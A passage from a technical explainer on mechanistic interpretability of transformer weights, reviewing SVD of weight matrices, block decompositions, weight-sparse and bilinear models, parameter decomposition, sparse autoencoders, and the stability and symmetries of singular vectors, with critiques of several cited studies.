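Networks can even depend on modes that training has hardly changed. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed modes from those two layers in each network until the remaining singular values added up to only 20 per cent of the original total. The normal network still reached 50 per cent, but the frozen one fell to random guessing. Its later layers had apparently learned to use details of the random layers' output that were spread over many modes. A network may therefore still need a matrix whose spectrum matches the baseline, even though the match is evidence that the matrix learned little.

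In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied the same baseline to the attention matrices of 11 models. In four of these models, they removed modes from above or below an estimated upper limit of the random range. They then tested the damaged models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on both.

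| Model | Modes removed | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 112,458 above the limit | 81.4 to 25.6 | 62.7 to 26.9 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 139,423 random ones below it | 76.1 to 75.4 | 35.2 to 29.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 random ones below it | 76.0 to 71.0 | 45.8 to 32.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 random ones below it, value matrices only | 82.1 to 64.9 | 66.0 to 25.4 |

Dewage and colleagues conclude that the modes above the limit contain most of what the attention matrices have learned. The Mistral result is less striking than it looks, because those modes make up about a third of the modes in Mistral's attention matrices. The limit is also too low. Dewage and colleagues estimated it from the median squared singular value, and for a square matrix it is twice that median. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, about 31 per cent of the singular values in a random square matrix would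 exceed it. In LLaMA-2-7B, whose attention matrices are square, 34 to 37 per cent did. Most of these outliers could therefore have occurred by chance, and the experiment amounts to removing the largest third of the modes.

Modes below the limit should have been mostly noise, but in the other rows, removing them lowered LLaMA-2's MMLU score by almost 13 points and LLaMA-3's to chance level. Dewage and colleagues accept that this part of the spectrum contains learned information. They also point out that trained matrices often have spectra with long tails, so no sharp boundary separates signal from noise.

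### A large mode needs the right inputs

Even a mode with a large singular value has little effect if the inputs rarely point along its reading direction. The average squared length of its output is

σ² × the average of (v·x)²

Suppose one mode has a singular value of 20, but inputs typically have a projection of only 0.01 onto its reading direction. Its output then has a length of about 0.2. A mode with a singular value of 1 and a typical projection of 3 produces an output with a length of about 3, which is 15 times as long.

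Inactive modes do not explain what the network normally does, but they may still be worth labelling, because an unusual input might activate them.

### Decomposing a matrix in blocks

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested how well the modes of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B match its real outputs. They split the columns of a matrix into blocks, typically 512 wide, and decomposed each block separately. Each block acts on only some of the input coordinates. For example, the second MLP matrix has one column for each of the MLP's 9,216 neurons, so it splits into 18 blocks at that width.

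They compared the block modes with the same number of modes from the whole matrix, with single columns and with random directions. For each writing direction u, they calculated the share of the matrix's output Δh that points along it, averaged over 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text:

average of (Δh·u)² / ‖Δh‖²

The score, called energy lift, is this share minus the share for a random direction. The table gives the mean for each set of directions.

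| Matrix | Layer | Block modes | Whole-matrix modes | Single columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| MLP output | 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| MLP output | 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Attention output | 0 | 0.192 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Attention output | 12 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Attention output | 25 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

In the MLP output of layer 12, the average block mode captured about eight times as much of the output as the average mode of the whole matrix. Single columns, the writing vectors of individual neurons, also did slightly better there than whole-matrix modes. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that one SVD of the entire matrix summarises its real outputs poorly. In the last layer, 25, block modes and whole-matrix modes tied for the MLP.

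However, averaging the scores puts the whole-matrix modes at a disadvantage. Their writing directions are perpendicular, so their shares of the output cannot add up to more than 1. Modes from different blocks may point in nearly the same direction. Suppose that half of the output lies along one direction. Two blocks could each return that direction, for an average of 0.5. The whole matrix would return it only once, and if its next mode captured 0.1, the average would be 0.3, even though its two modes together captured 0.6 of the output and the two block modes captured only 0.5.

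This probably explains much of the difference. Two modes from each of 18 blocks would give 36 directions. If these were perpendicular, each could capture on average at most 1/36 of the output, or 0.028. The average of 0.015 would mean that the 36 whole-matrix modes together captured about 54 per cent of the output. The block modes' average of 0.122 would add up to 4.4 times the output, which is possible only if their directions overlap heavily. A fairer test would measure how much of the output each set of modes can reconstruct together. Manvi and Tajreen did this for the block modes but gave no corresponding figure for the whole matrix.

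The headline result, that block modes passed on all 182 matrices, is also weak because the rules were lenient. Block modes needed to beat random directions by only 0.005, or 0.002 in some cases, and could score slightly below the whole-matrix modes. The program also tried several block widths and kept the best trial that passed. All the results come from one model. The study shows why an analyst should compare modes with real outputs, but it does not establish that decomposing blocks is better than decomposing the whole matrix.

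### The function between two matrices

Even a perfect description of both matrices in an MLP would not describe the MLP, because the nonlinear function g acts between them. Consider an MLP with one input, two neurons, one output and ReLU as g:

MLP(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For an input of 3, the neurons receive 3 and −3, the ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For an input of −3, the output is also 3. The MLP computes the absolute value of x.

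The first matrix has one mode, which writes along (1, −1)/√2 in the space of neurons. The second matrix also has one mode, which reads along (1, 1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, so someone looking only at the modes would conclude that nothing passes between the matrices and the MLP always returns zero. Both decompositions are correct, but they omit the activation function between the matrices, and all of the output depends on it.

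After g sets some neurons to zero, the result no longer lies along the first matrix's output direction. Matching the modes of the two matrices therefore requires running the network. Transcoders avoid this difficulty.

Llama and Gemma have an additional complication, because their MLPs contain a third matrix that acts as a gate:

MLP(x) = W_down(g(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means the network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gate can shut off any output of W_up, so the modes of W_up alone don't reliably show what reaches W_down. Manvi and Tajreen found that the original W_up failed their tests despite the lenient rules. It passed only after they multiplied each row by the gate's average value on real text, which again makes the decomposition depend on data.

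Millidge and Black acknowledge that SVD cannot reveal nonlinear representations, but argue that much of a transformer is close to linear. Apart from the rescaling, every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. The argument is strongest for OV matrices. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the earlier tokens' residual streams, so its OV modes describe that step completely.

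The decomposition doesn't account for later layers, which are nonlinear and can change what a direction means for the final prediction. Manvi and Tajreen added writing directions to Gemma's residual stream and compared the resulting changes in the logits with each direction's vocabulary projection. For MLP directions in the first six layers, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07, so the projection predicted almost nothing about the effect. The correlation rose to 0.91 in the last layer. For attention directions, it ranged from 0 to 0.53 in the early layers and reached 0.75 in the last.

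## Can a single number in a weight matrix be explained?

SVD splits each entry of a weight matrix into one contribution per mode. The entry in row a and column b is

w_ab = σ₁u₁(a)v₁(b) + σ₂u₂(a)v₂(b) + … + σᵣuᵣ(a)vᵣ(b)

where u₁(a) is coordinate a of the first mode's writing direction and v₁(b) is coordinate b of its reading direction. In the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for instance, the upper right entry was 1.5 from the larger mode minus 0.5 from the smaller. The second input coordinate raises the first output coordinate through the mode that responds to the sum of the inputs. It lowers the same output, by a third as much, through the mode that responds to their difference. This explains the entry completely, because there are only two modes and both have a clear function.

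### An exact sum with a thousand terms

In the first MLP matrix of GPT-2 Medium, every entry is a sum of 1,024 contributions, one from each singular mode. Treating the matrix as random gives a rough estimate of their size. A unit vector has coordinates of about 1/32 in the 1,024-dimensional residual stream and about 1/64 in the space of 4,096 neurons. If the entries have typical size s, a typical singular value is about 64s. A typical mode then contributes 64s/(32 × 64), or s/32, which is about 3 per cent of a typical entry. Some contributions are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel. Their absolute values would add up to about 20 times the size of the entry.

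Because a trained matrix isn't random, its largest modes may contribute more than this, but most entries would still need hundreds of terms. A thousand-term explanation that began "plus 3 per cent for journals, minus 2 per cent for rain" could be right in every term and still be useless to a reader. It also wouldn't help much with editing the weight, since setting one entry to zero slightly changes nearly all the modes.

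Whether a single entry can be explained also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the small matrix's axes to align with its modes makes each nonzero entry one entire mode. So a single entry can have a simple explanation if the network's axes line up with what the network computes. Nothing guarantees this in an ordinary transformer's residual stream. In response, some researchers have trained networks with more meaningful axes, and others have looked for better pieces than SVD's modes.

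### Training most of the weights to be zero

Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros usually makes many of those zeros nonzero, so a network that has to keep them is less free to store its concepts along arbitrary directions. In work at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code under this constraint (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed all weights to be nonzero at first, then gradually reduced the nonzero share, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

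They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still reach a fixed level of performance when they replaced all other activations with their averages. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model (one with no forced zeros) that predicted code equally well.

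The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron in an early MLP detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's signal to predict the closing one. A person can state what each weight in this circuit does. For example, one weight connects the detector to the part of the head that determines where it attends.

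Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, which is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible label would be. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake.

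Still, a circuit explains what a weight does for only one task. The quotation mark task uses only nine of the 41 connections between its circuit's main components and the rest of the network. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

A readable sparse network also doesn't explain the weights of an existing dense one. The researchers tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. The bridges can therefore transfer some concepts, but they don't explain what any individual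 weight in the dense model means.

### Testing weights one at a time

A weight might matter for many tasks, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) looks for explanations that hold across all of a model's usual text. Its limited goal is to find a short rule for when a weight matters.

One method sets a single MLP weight to zero, runs the model on a body of text, and measures how much each next-token prediction changes. It collects the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For one weight in a sparse OpenAI model, the chosen rule is true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

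To score a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. The share of the lost performance that this restores is the rule's recovery. The program then does the opposite, keeping the weight only where the rule does not hold, and calls the restored share the inverse. The score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule must also hold at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always held would recover all of the loss without explaining the weight. Under this limit, a rule that picked positions at random would score at most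 about 0.5.

The researchers tested four models. A sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories have the same architecture, which makes them the fairest comparison. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column includes only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text passed reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule (%) | One new sample (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
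|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the most trustworthy, and it changes the conclusion considerably. The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample. With ten samples, the figure for dense models falls to almost zero. In Pythia, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text rather than the weights themselves.

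Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four networks stayed the same. The comparison between sparse and dense networks is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Some of the successful explanations are more detailed than a label for the whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights respond to different kinds of numbers, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron for verbs of speech has some input weights that respond to "said" or "whispered" and others that respond to "thought" or "believed" and lower its activation.

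But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that includes the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 per cent of the weights and need no explaining. Some weights may lack a reliable rule only because the rules are too limited. One weight in the quotation mark circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the preceding eight. A Python function of nearby tokens also can't easily test whether a phrase refers to a person. And a rule for when a weight matters doesn't describe what the weight does then.

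### MLPs without an activation function

The nonlinear function between an MLP's two matrices prevents SVD from describing the layer as a whole. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied an MLP that does without it. Like the gated MLPs in Llama and Gemma, a bilinear MLP multiplies the outputs of two matrices entry by entry, but it applies no activation function to either:

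MLP(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Each neuron's output is a product of two dot products with x, so it is a sum of terms that each contain two input coordinates multiplied together. Any chosen output direction d adds up the neurons with fixed weights, which gives another sum of the same kind:

d · MLP(x) = xᵀQx

The matrix Q depends only on the weights and on d. Its entry in row i and column j states how strongly input coordinates i and j together affect the output. Only the total for each pair matters, so we can split it equally between the two matching entries and make Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix always has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, …, which are directions that it stretches or reverses without turning. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the corresponding eigenvalues, then

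d · MLP(x) = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This is exact for the entire layer. The simplest case is an MLP that multiplies its two inputs, x₁x₂. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, so the output is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one input is active, the two terms cancel. If both are active and positive, the first term is larger, so the layer detects the combination.

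Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates on negations such as "not" and "never" and promotes words like "good" as the next token. Its Q matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Input features that promote words like "bad" activate both eigenvectors about equally, so the two contributions cancel unless a "not" feature is also active. If it is, the layer switches the prediction from negative words to positive ones. When the researchers rewrote Q in terms of such features instead of raw coordinates, they could interpret single entries, for instance as the combined effect of a "not" feature and a "bad" feature.

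They picked this example by hand, but it was common for only a few eigenvalues to be large. Across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75, measured only where the feature was active.

The method needs a meaningful output direction d to start from. In a shallow image classifier, the output matrix supplies one for each class. In the language models, the directions came from sparse autoencoders, which need data. Without such directions, an analyst can flatten the layer's full table of interactions into an ordinary matrix and apply SVD to it. The eigenvectors for one output are also perpendicular to each other, and Pearce and colleagues expect this to limit their clarity when many of them matter. Bilinear models performed as well as standard gated ones for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount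 of data, but existing models such as Llama would need retraining to use bilinear layers.

### Pieces that can outnumber the dimensions

Parameter decomposition works on networks that already exist. Like SVD, it writes a matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write another:

W = p₁q₁ᵀ + p₂q₂ᵀ + … + p_C q_Cᵀ

Here q is the reading direction and p is the writing direction, and neither needs to have length one. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than dimensions, so the pieces can match features in superposition. Infinitely many such sums equal W, and the method searches for one in which the network needs as few pieces as possible for each input.

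*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach with components that could each span every matrix in the network. It used gradients to estimate how important each component was for an input, and trained the k most important ones to reproduce the network's output. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on k, which the analyst had to choose in advance.

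Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to the simpler pieces in the formula above and replaced the fixed k with learned importances. For each input, small helper networks assign every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The program then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. Training adjusts the pieces and the helpers towards three goals at once:

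- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The output stays the same despite the random shrinking.
- The importances are as low as possible.

The researchers tested this on a small network that stores five features in two dimensions. They allowed the method up to 20 pieces, and it used five. The directions of those pieces matched the features with a cosine similarity of 1.000. SVD can find at most two modes in that matrix.

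In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random shrinking was too weak a test, so they added an adversarial optimiser that searches for the combination of shrunken pieces that damages the output most. This reveals pieces that seem unnecessary only because their effects cancel when all of them are missing.

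The method used about 10,000 pieces for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, or about 415 per matrix. An average of 205 pieces mattered at a given token, or about nine per matrix. An entry of such a matrix is still a sum of hundreds of terms, but only about nine of them should matter for a particular input, which makes the explanation much more manageable than one with a thousand modes. Many pieces have clear triggers. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Attention pieces usually span several heads, which an SVD of each head's matrices would miss.

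Some of SVD's problems remain. In some runs, Bushnaq and colleagues found that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the reading direction or against it. They added a penalty on frequently used pieces to separate the two computations.

The explanations are also less faithful than the sum of the pieces suggests. All the pieces together predict text almost as well as the original model, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. With only the pieces whose importance is above zero, the loss is 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. When the adversary searched for longer, it found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. The researchers argue that it would be too strict to require complete resistance to such attacks, because an adversary can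 add up tiny amounts of interference from many inactive pieces, but they think their decomposition should be more robust than it is.

The method takes considerable computation and tuning. Training took 400,000 steps on text, and a new model usually requires adjusting about six settings. The helper was also a transformer, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helped to explain.

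### Sparse autoencoders and the price of each method

A sparse autoencoder avoids the limit on the number of directions in another way, by decomposing activations instead of weights. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list z and then rebuilds x from it:

z = ReLU(Ex + c), x ≈ Dz

Training adjusts E, c and D so that the rebuilt vector is close to x while most entries of z are zero. Each column of D is a direction for one feature. D can have far more columns than x has coordinates, and the columns can overlap.

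These features can provide better axes for the matrix, though they don't explain a weight by themselves. If f is a feature that a matrix W reads and h is one that it writes, hᵀWf measures how strongly f promotes h. Pearce and colleagues used the equivalent calculation for the entry that combines the "not" and "bad" features. An entry has a meaning once the matrix is rewritten in these axes, but the original entry is still a mixture.

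The rebuilt activations are approximate, and the errors can be large. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a case in which activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the originals in one layer of GPT-4. The resulting model performed about as well as GPT-4 had after 10 per cent of its training.

The number of features can also affect what they mean, because a larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this in transcoders, which imitate MLPs in a similar way. When they made a transcoder eight times larger, 57 per cent of the smaller version's features had more than one close match in the larger one. The figure was 2.7 per cent for parameter decomposition with the same increase in capacity.

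| Method | Data needed | Training needed | Faithfulness to the original model | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | None | None | Exact for each matrix | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | An extra network | Approximate | Yes |
| Parameter decomposition | A large body of text | The pieces and a helper network | Nearly exact as a sum, approximate with few pieces | Yes |
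| Bilinear MLP | Usually, to find output directions | A new model | Exact for its own MLPs | Only across different outputs |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Text to train the model and test its weights | A new model, at 100 to 1,000 times the cost | Exact for itself, not for a dense model | Reduced but still present |

SVD needs by far the least computation of these methods. An ordinary computer can decompose an MLP matrix from GPT-2 Medium in seconds, and the user doesn't have to balance penalties or choose the number of features. It also works on much larger models. Staats and colleagues decomposed the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

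The modes from singular value decomposition also add up to the original matrix, apart from rounding errors, so an analyst who finds no function for a mode at least knows that it is part of the network. A feature in a sparse autoencoder might be a product of the autoencoder's own training. The learned pieces are probably easier to interpret than modes in matrices that handle many overlapping features, but Bushnaq and colleagues compared the pieces' interpretability with that of transcoder features, not modes of the same matrices. It is therefore unclear how much the extra training improves interpretability.

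## When does a matrix have only one set of singular vectors?

Some matrices have many valid sets of modes, even though SVD has no penalties to tune and no random starting point. Others have only one set, but a tiny change in the weights would produce quite different modes. Even when a matrix's modes are stable, another network with different weights, and so different modes, can compute exactly the same function.

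### Signs and ties

Flipping the signs of both of a mode's directions together leaves the matrix unchanged. *SVD-ViT* (2026) notes that each mode can be flipped independently of the others, so the 64 modes of an attention head in GPT-2 Medium have 2⁶⁴ equally valid combinations of signs.

Arbitrary signs can cause problems when a program uses the directions as data. *SVD-ViT*, for example, turns the singular vectors of an image model's features into tokens for later layers, where inconsistent signs may make training unstable. For labeling directions, any fixed rule for choosing the sign is enough. Molina kept the version of each mode whose writing direction came closest to some token's vector. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) compares two directions by choosing their signs so that their dot product is not negative.

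Ties between singular values are more serious. If two modes share the singular value σ, we can pick any angle θ and replace their writing directions with

u₁′ = u₁ cos θ + u₂ sin θ

u₂′ = −u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ

As long as the reading directions turn by the same angle, the sum of the two modes stays the same:

σu₁′v₁′ᵀ + σu₂′v₂′ᵀ = σu₁v₁ᵀ + σu₂v₂ᵀ

Suppose one mode reads "snow" and writes "cold", and another with the same singular value reads "umbrella" and writes "rain". Rotating the two modes together by 45 degrees gives a new pair. One reads a blend of "snow" and "umbrella" and writes a blend of "cold" and "rain". The other reads the difference between "snow" and "umbrella" and writes the difference between "cold" and "rain". Both decompositions are correct, but an analyst would label them differently. The matrix determines only the plane the two modes read from, the plane they write to,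 and how the first maps onto the second.

The largest group of equal singular values in an OV matrix is the group of zeros. In GPT-2 Medium, the last 960 of the 1,024 singular values are zero. Software that returns a full set of 1,024 directions fills those 960 places with arbitrary perpendicular directions, which have no meaning to label.

### How far a small change can turn a mode

Exact ties between nonzero singular values are unlikely in a trained matrix, but near-ties are common and cause almost the same problem. Let E be a small change to a matrix, and let ‖E‖ be the greatest length E gives to any vector of length one. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value changes by more than ‖E‖. But the directions of a mode can turn by an angle as large as roughly ‖E‖ divided by the gap between its singular value and the nearest other one.

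Davis and Kahan proved a bound of this kind for symmetric matrices in 1970. In the simpler version by Yu and colleagues, an eigenvector turns by an angle θ that satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

where the gap is the distance from its eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue before the change. Wedin extended the theory to the singular vectors of any matrix in 1972. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) includes a proof that if ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁, then

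sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

Here θ is the largest principal angle between the subspaces that the top k modes span before and after the change. The bound holds for both reading and writing directions. To find the principal angles between two subspaces, we take a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans each one and form the matrix of dot products between the two sets. The singular values of that matrix are the cosines of the angles.

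A two-by-two example shows how much the gap matters. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99 has modes along the two axes. Adding a change E that puts 0.01 in both off-diagonal entries, so that ‖E‖ = 0.01, rotates the modes by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/gap. The table compares this matrix with one whose diagonal entries are 1 and 0.5.

| Singular values before | Gap | Singular values after | Most the bound allows | Actual turn |
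|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.006 and 0.984 | No limit | 32° |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0002 and 0.4998 | 2.3° | 1.1° |

The same change to the weights turns one pair of modes almost 30 times as far as the other. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives a more extreme example, a matrix with diagonal entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Replacing both with 1 and putting ε in the off-diagonal entries turns the modes by 45 degrees, however small ε is.

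Nearly tied modes can still span a stable subspace. If a matrix has singular values of 1, 0.99 and 0.3, a change of size 0.01 can thoroughly mix the top two modes. But the second and third singular values differ by 0.69, so by Wedin's bound the plane spanned by the top two modes turns by less than 1 degree. Labeling that plane would be more reliable than labeling each mode separately.

These bounds describe the worst case. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that the classical bound is sharp, but prove a better one for changes that are uncorrelated with the matrix. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) also improves the bounds for random changes. Better bounds are possible because E mixes two modes only to the extent that it connects the reading direction of one to the writing direction of the other. A random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with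 entries of typical size s stretches some direction by about 64s, but connects any given pair of modes by only about s. Random noise would therefore substantially mix two neighbouring modes only if their gap were comparable to s or smaller. Training updates depend on the existing weights, so they may not behave like random noise.

### Are an attention head's singular values too close together?

A commenter raised this objection soon after Millidge and Black published their labels for GPT-2 in 2022, pointing out that nearly all the singular values in their graph of an OV matrix's spectrum seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. Such a matrix does little more than copy one subspace onto another, so its individual singular vectors would be close to arbitrary and only the subspaces would be meaningful.

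The authors agreed that near-ties between singular values make modes unstable but replied that the graph was misleading. It included the values beyond the 64th, which are almost zero, and on a logarithmic scale the drop to them made the first 64 look equal. When the authors replotted only the first 64, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was very close to its neighbours. They had also found that the first few values fell faster than this exponential trend.

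This is a good answer for the leading modes but a weaker one for the rest. If the singular values fell exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each would be about 4 per cent smaller than the one before. The gap between neighbouring values would be about 0.44 at the top of the spectrum and 0.03 at the bottom. By Wedin's bound, a change of size 0.03 could turn the top mode by at most about 4 degrees, but it could mix the last few completely. Spacing the values evenly on a logarithmic scale does not keep the smaller modes stable, because the bounds depend on the absolute gap. Optimisers that flatten the spectrum would narrow the gaps further.

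The head with separate modes for cold, rain and dogs is also evidence against heavy mixing, but heads with a single broad subject are not.

Testing the modes' stability directly would be more conclusive than another graph. An analyst could add small random changes to the matrix, repeat the SVD, and record how far each mode turns and whether its top tokens change. Comparing two copies of the model saved shortly before the end of training would be more realistic, because training itself would produce the differences between them. A label that stayed the same in both tests would describe a stable mode of that matrix, though possibly not one that every network with the same function shares.

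### Reordering neurons and heads

An MLP's neurons have no natural order. If we shuffle the rows of its first matrix and the columns of its second in the same way, each neuron keeps its own input and output weights, so the MLP computes the same function:

W_in′ = PW_in, W_out′ = W_outPᵀ

Here P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders coordinates. Each MLP in GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 13,000 digits.

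*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) shows that reordering neurons can change the directions of the singular vectors but never the singular values. In a transformer, reordering shuffles only the coordinates on the neurons' side, so the directions in the residual stream and their token lists stay the same. In a plain stack of layers such as VGG-16, shuffling one layer's outputs also shuffles the next layer's inputs, so both of a mode's singular vectors can change, but the same images still activate the mode.

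The heads in an attention layer are interchangeable too, because the layer adds their outputs together. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this as a permutation of whole heads. "Head 3 of layer 22" therefore identifies a head only within one model, and head 3 in another training run need not correspond to it. The division into heads can also vary, since *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that two heads with the same QK matrix can share one OV matrix between them, for instance with half the singular values each. A network with a spare head could thus spread one head's work over two without changing its output.

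### The coordinates inside a head

The 64 coordinates inside a GPT-2 Medium head are arbitrary. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix G,

W_OW_V = (W_OG⁻¹)(GW_V)

so multiplying the value matrix by G and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the head's function intact. A similar pair of changes works for the query and key matrices. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives these freedoms as the reason why the separate matrices are not uniquely identifiable.

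Unlike a permutation, G can stretch as well as rotate, so it can change both the singular values and the singular vectors of W_V and W_O. The products W_OV and W_QK stay the same, which is the main reason to decompose them instead. G also does not change the 64-dimensional subspace of the stream that W_V reads from, or the one that W_O writes to. Staats and colleagues decomposed the separate matrices, so their spectra describe the stored weights and could differ in another network that computes the same function.

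Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows what can go wrong when a measurement depends on such choices. Kim multiplied some heads' query matrices by a constant c and divided the key matrices by c. The model's predictions stayed the same, but the gradients (how quickly the error changes with each weight) did not. In a classifier of film reviews, accuracy after removing the 22 heads ranked lowest by gradient was 94.84 per cent with one version of the weights and 50.92 per cent, close to guessing, with the other. The two sets of removed heads differed by only four heads. Kim's experiment concerned gradients, but ranking query matrices by their singular values would have the same problem.

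Many recent models, including Llama, restrict this freedom through rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which turn the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The score for a current token x and an earlier token z then becomes

xᵀW_QᵀR(Δ)W_Kz

where Δ is the distance between the tokens and R(Δ) rotates the head's coordinates in pairs. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, shows that only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair still leave the scores unchanged at every distance. However, RoPE also gives the head a different QK matrix at each distance, and each has its own modes. The usual product W_QᵀW_K describes a distance of zero.

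Bento measures how much the QK matrix changes with distance, relative to its size at distance zero. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the change was relatively small in induction heads, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model always ranked in the lowest 30 per cent. One set of QK modes should therefore describe these heads better than it describes heads whose matrices depend strongly on distance.

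### Rotating the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues observed that the axes of the residual stream are also arbitrary. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that the stream can be rotated by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the model's output, provided that each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ and each one that writes to it becomes QW. They used this to align the axes with the directions in which the stream varied most, then deleted the least important dimensions. This removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on tasks it had not been further trained to do.

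Vocabulary projection is unaffected because the token vectors rotate too:

(Qe_t) · (Qd) = e_t · d

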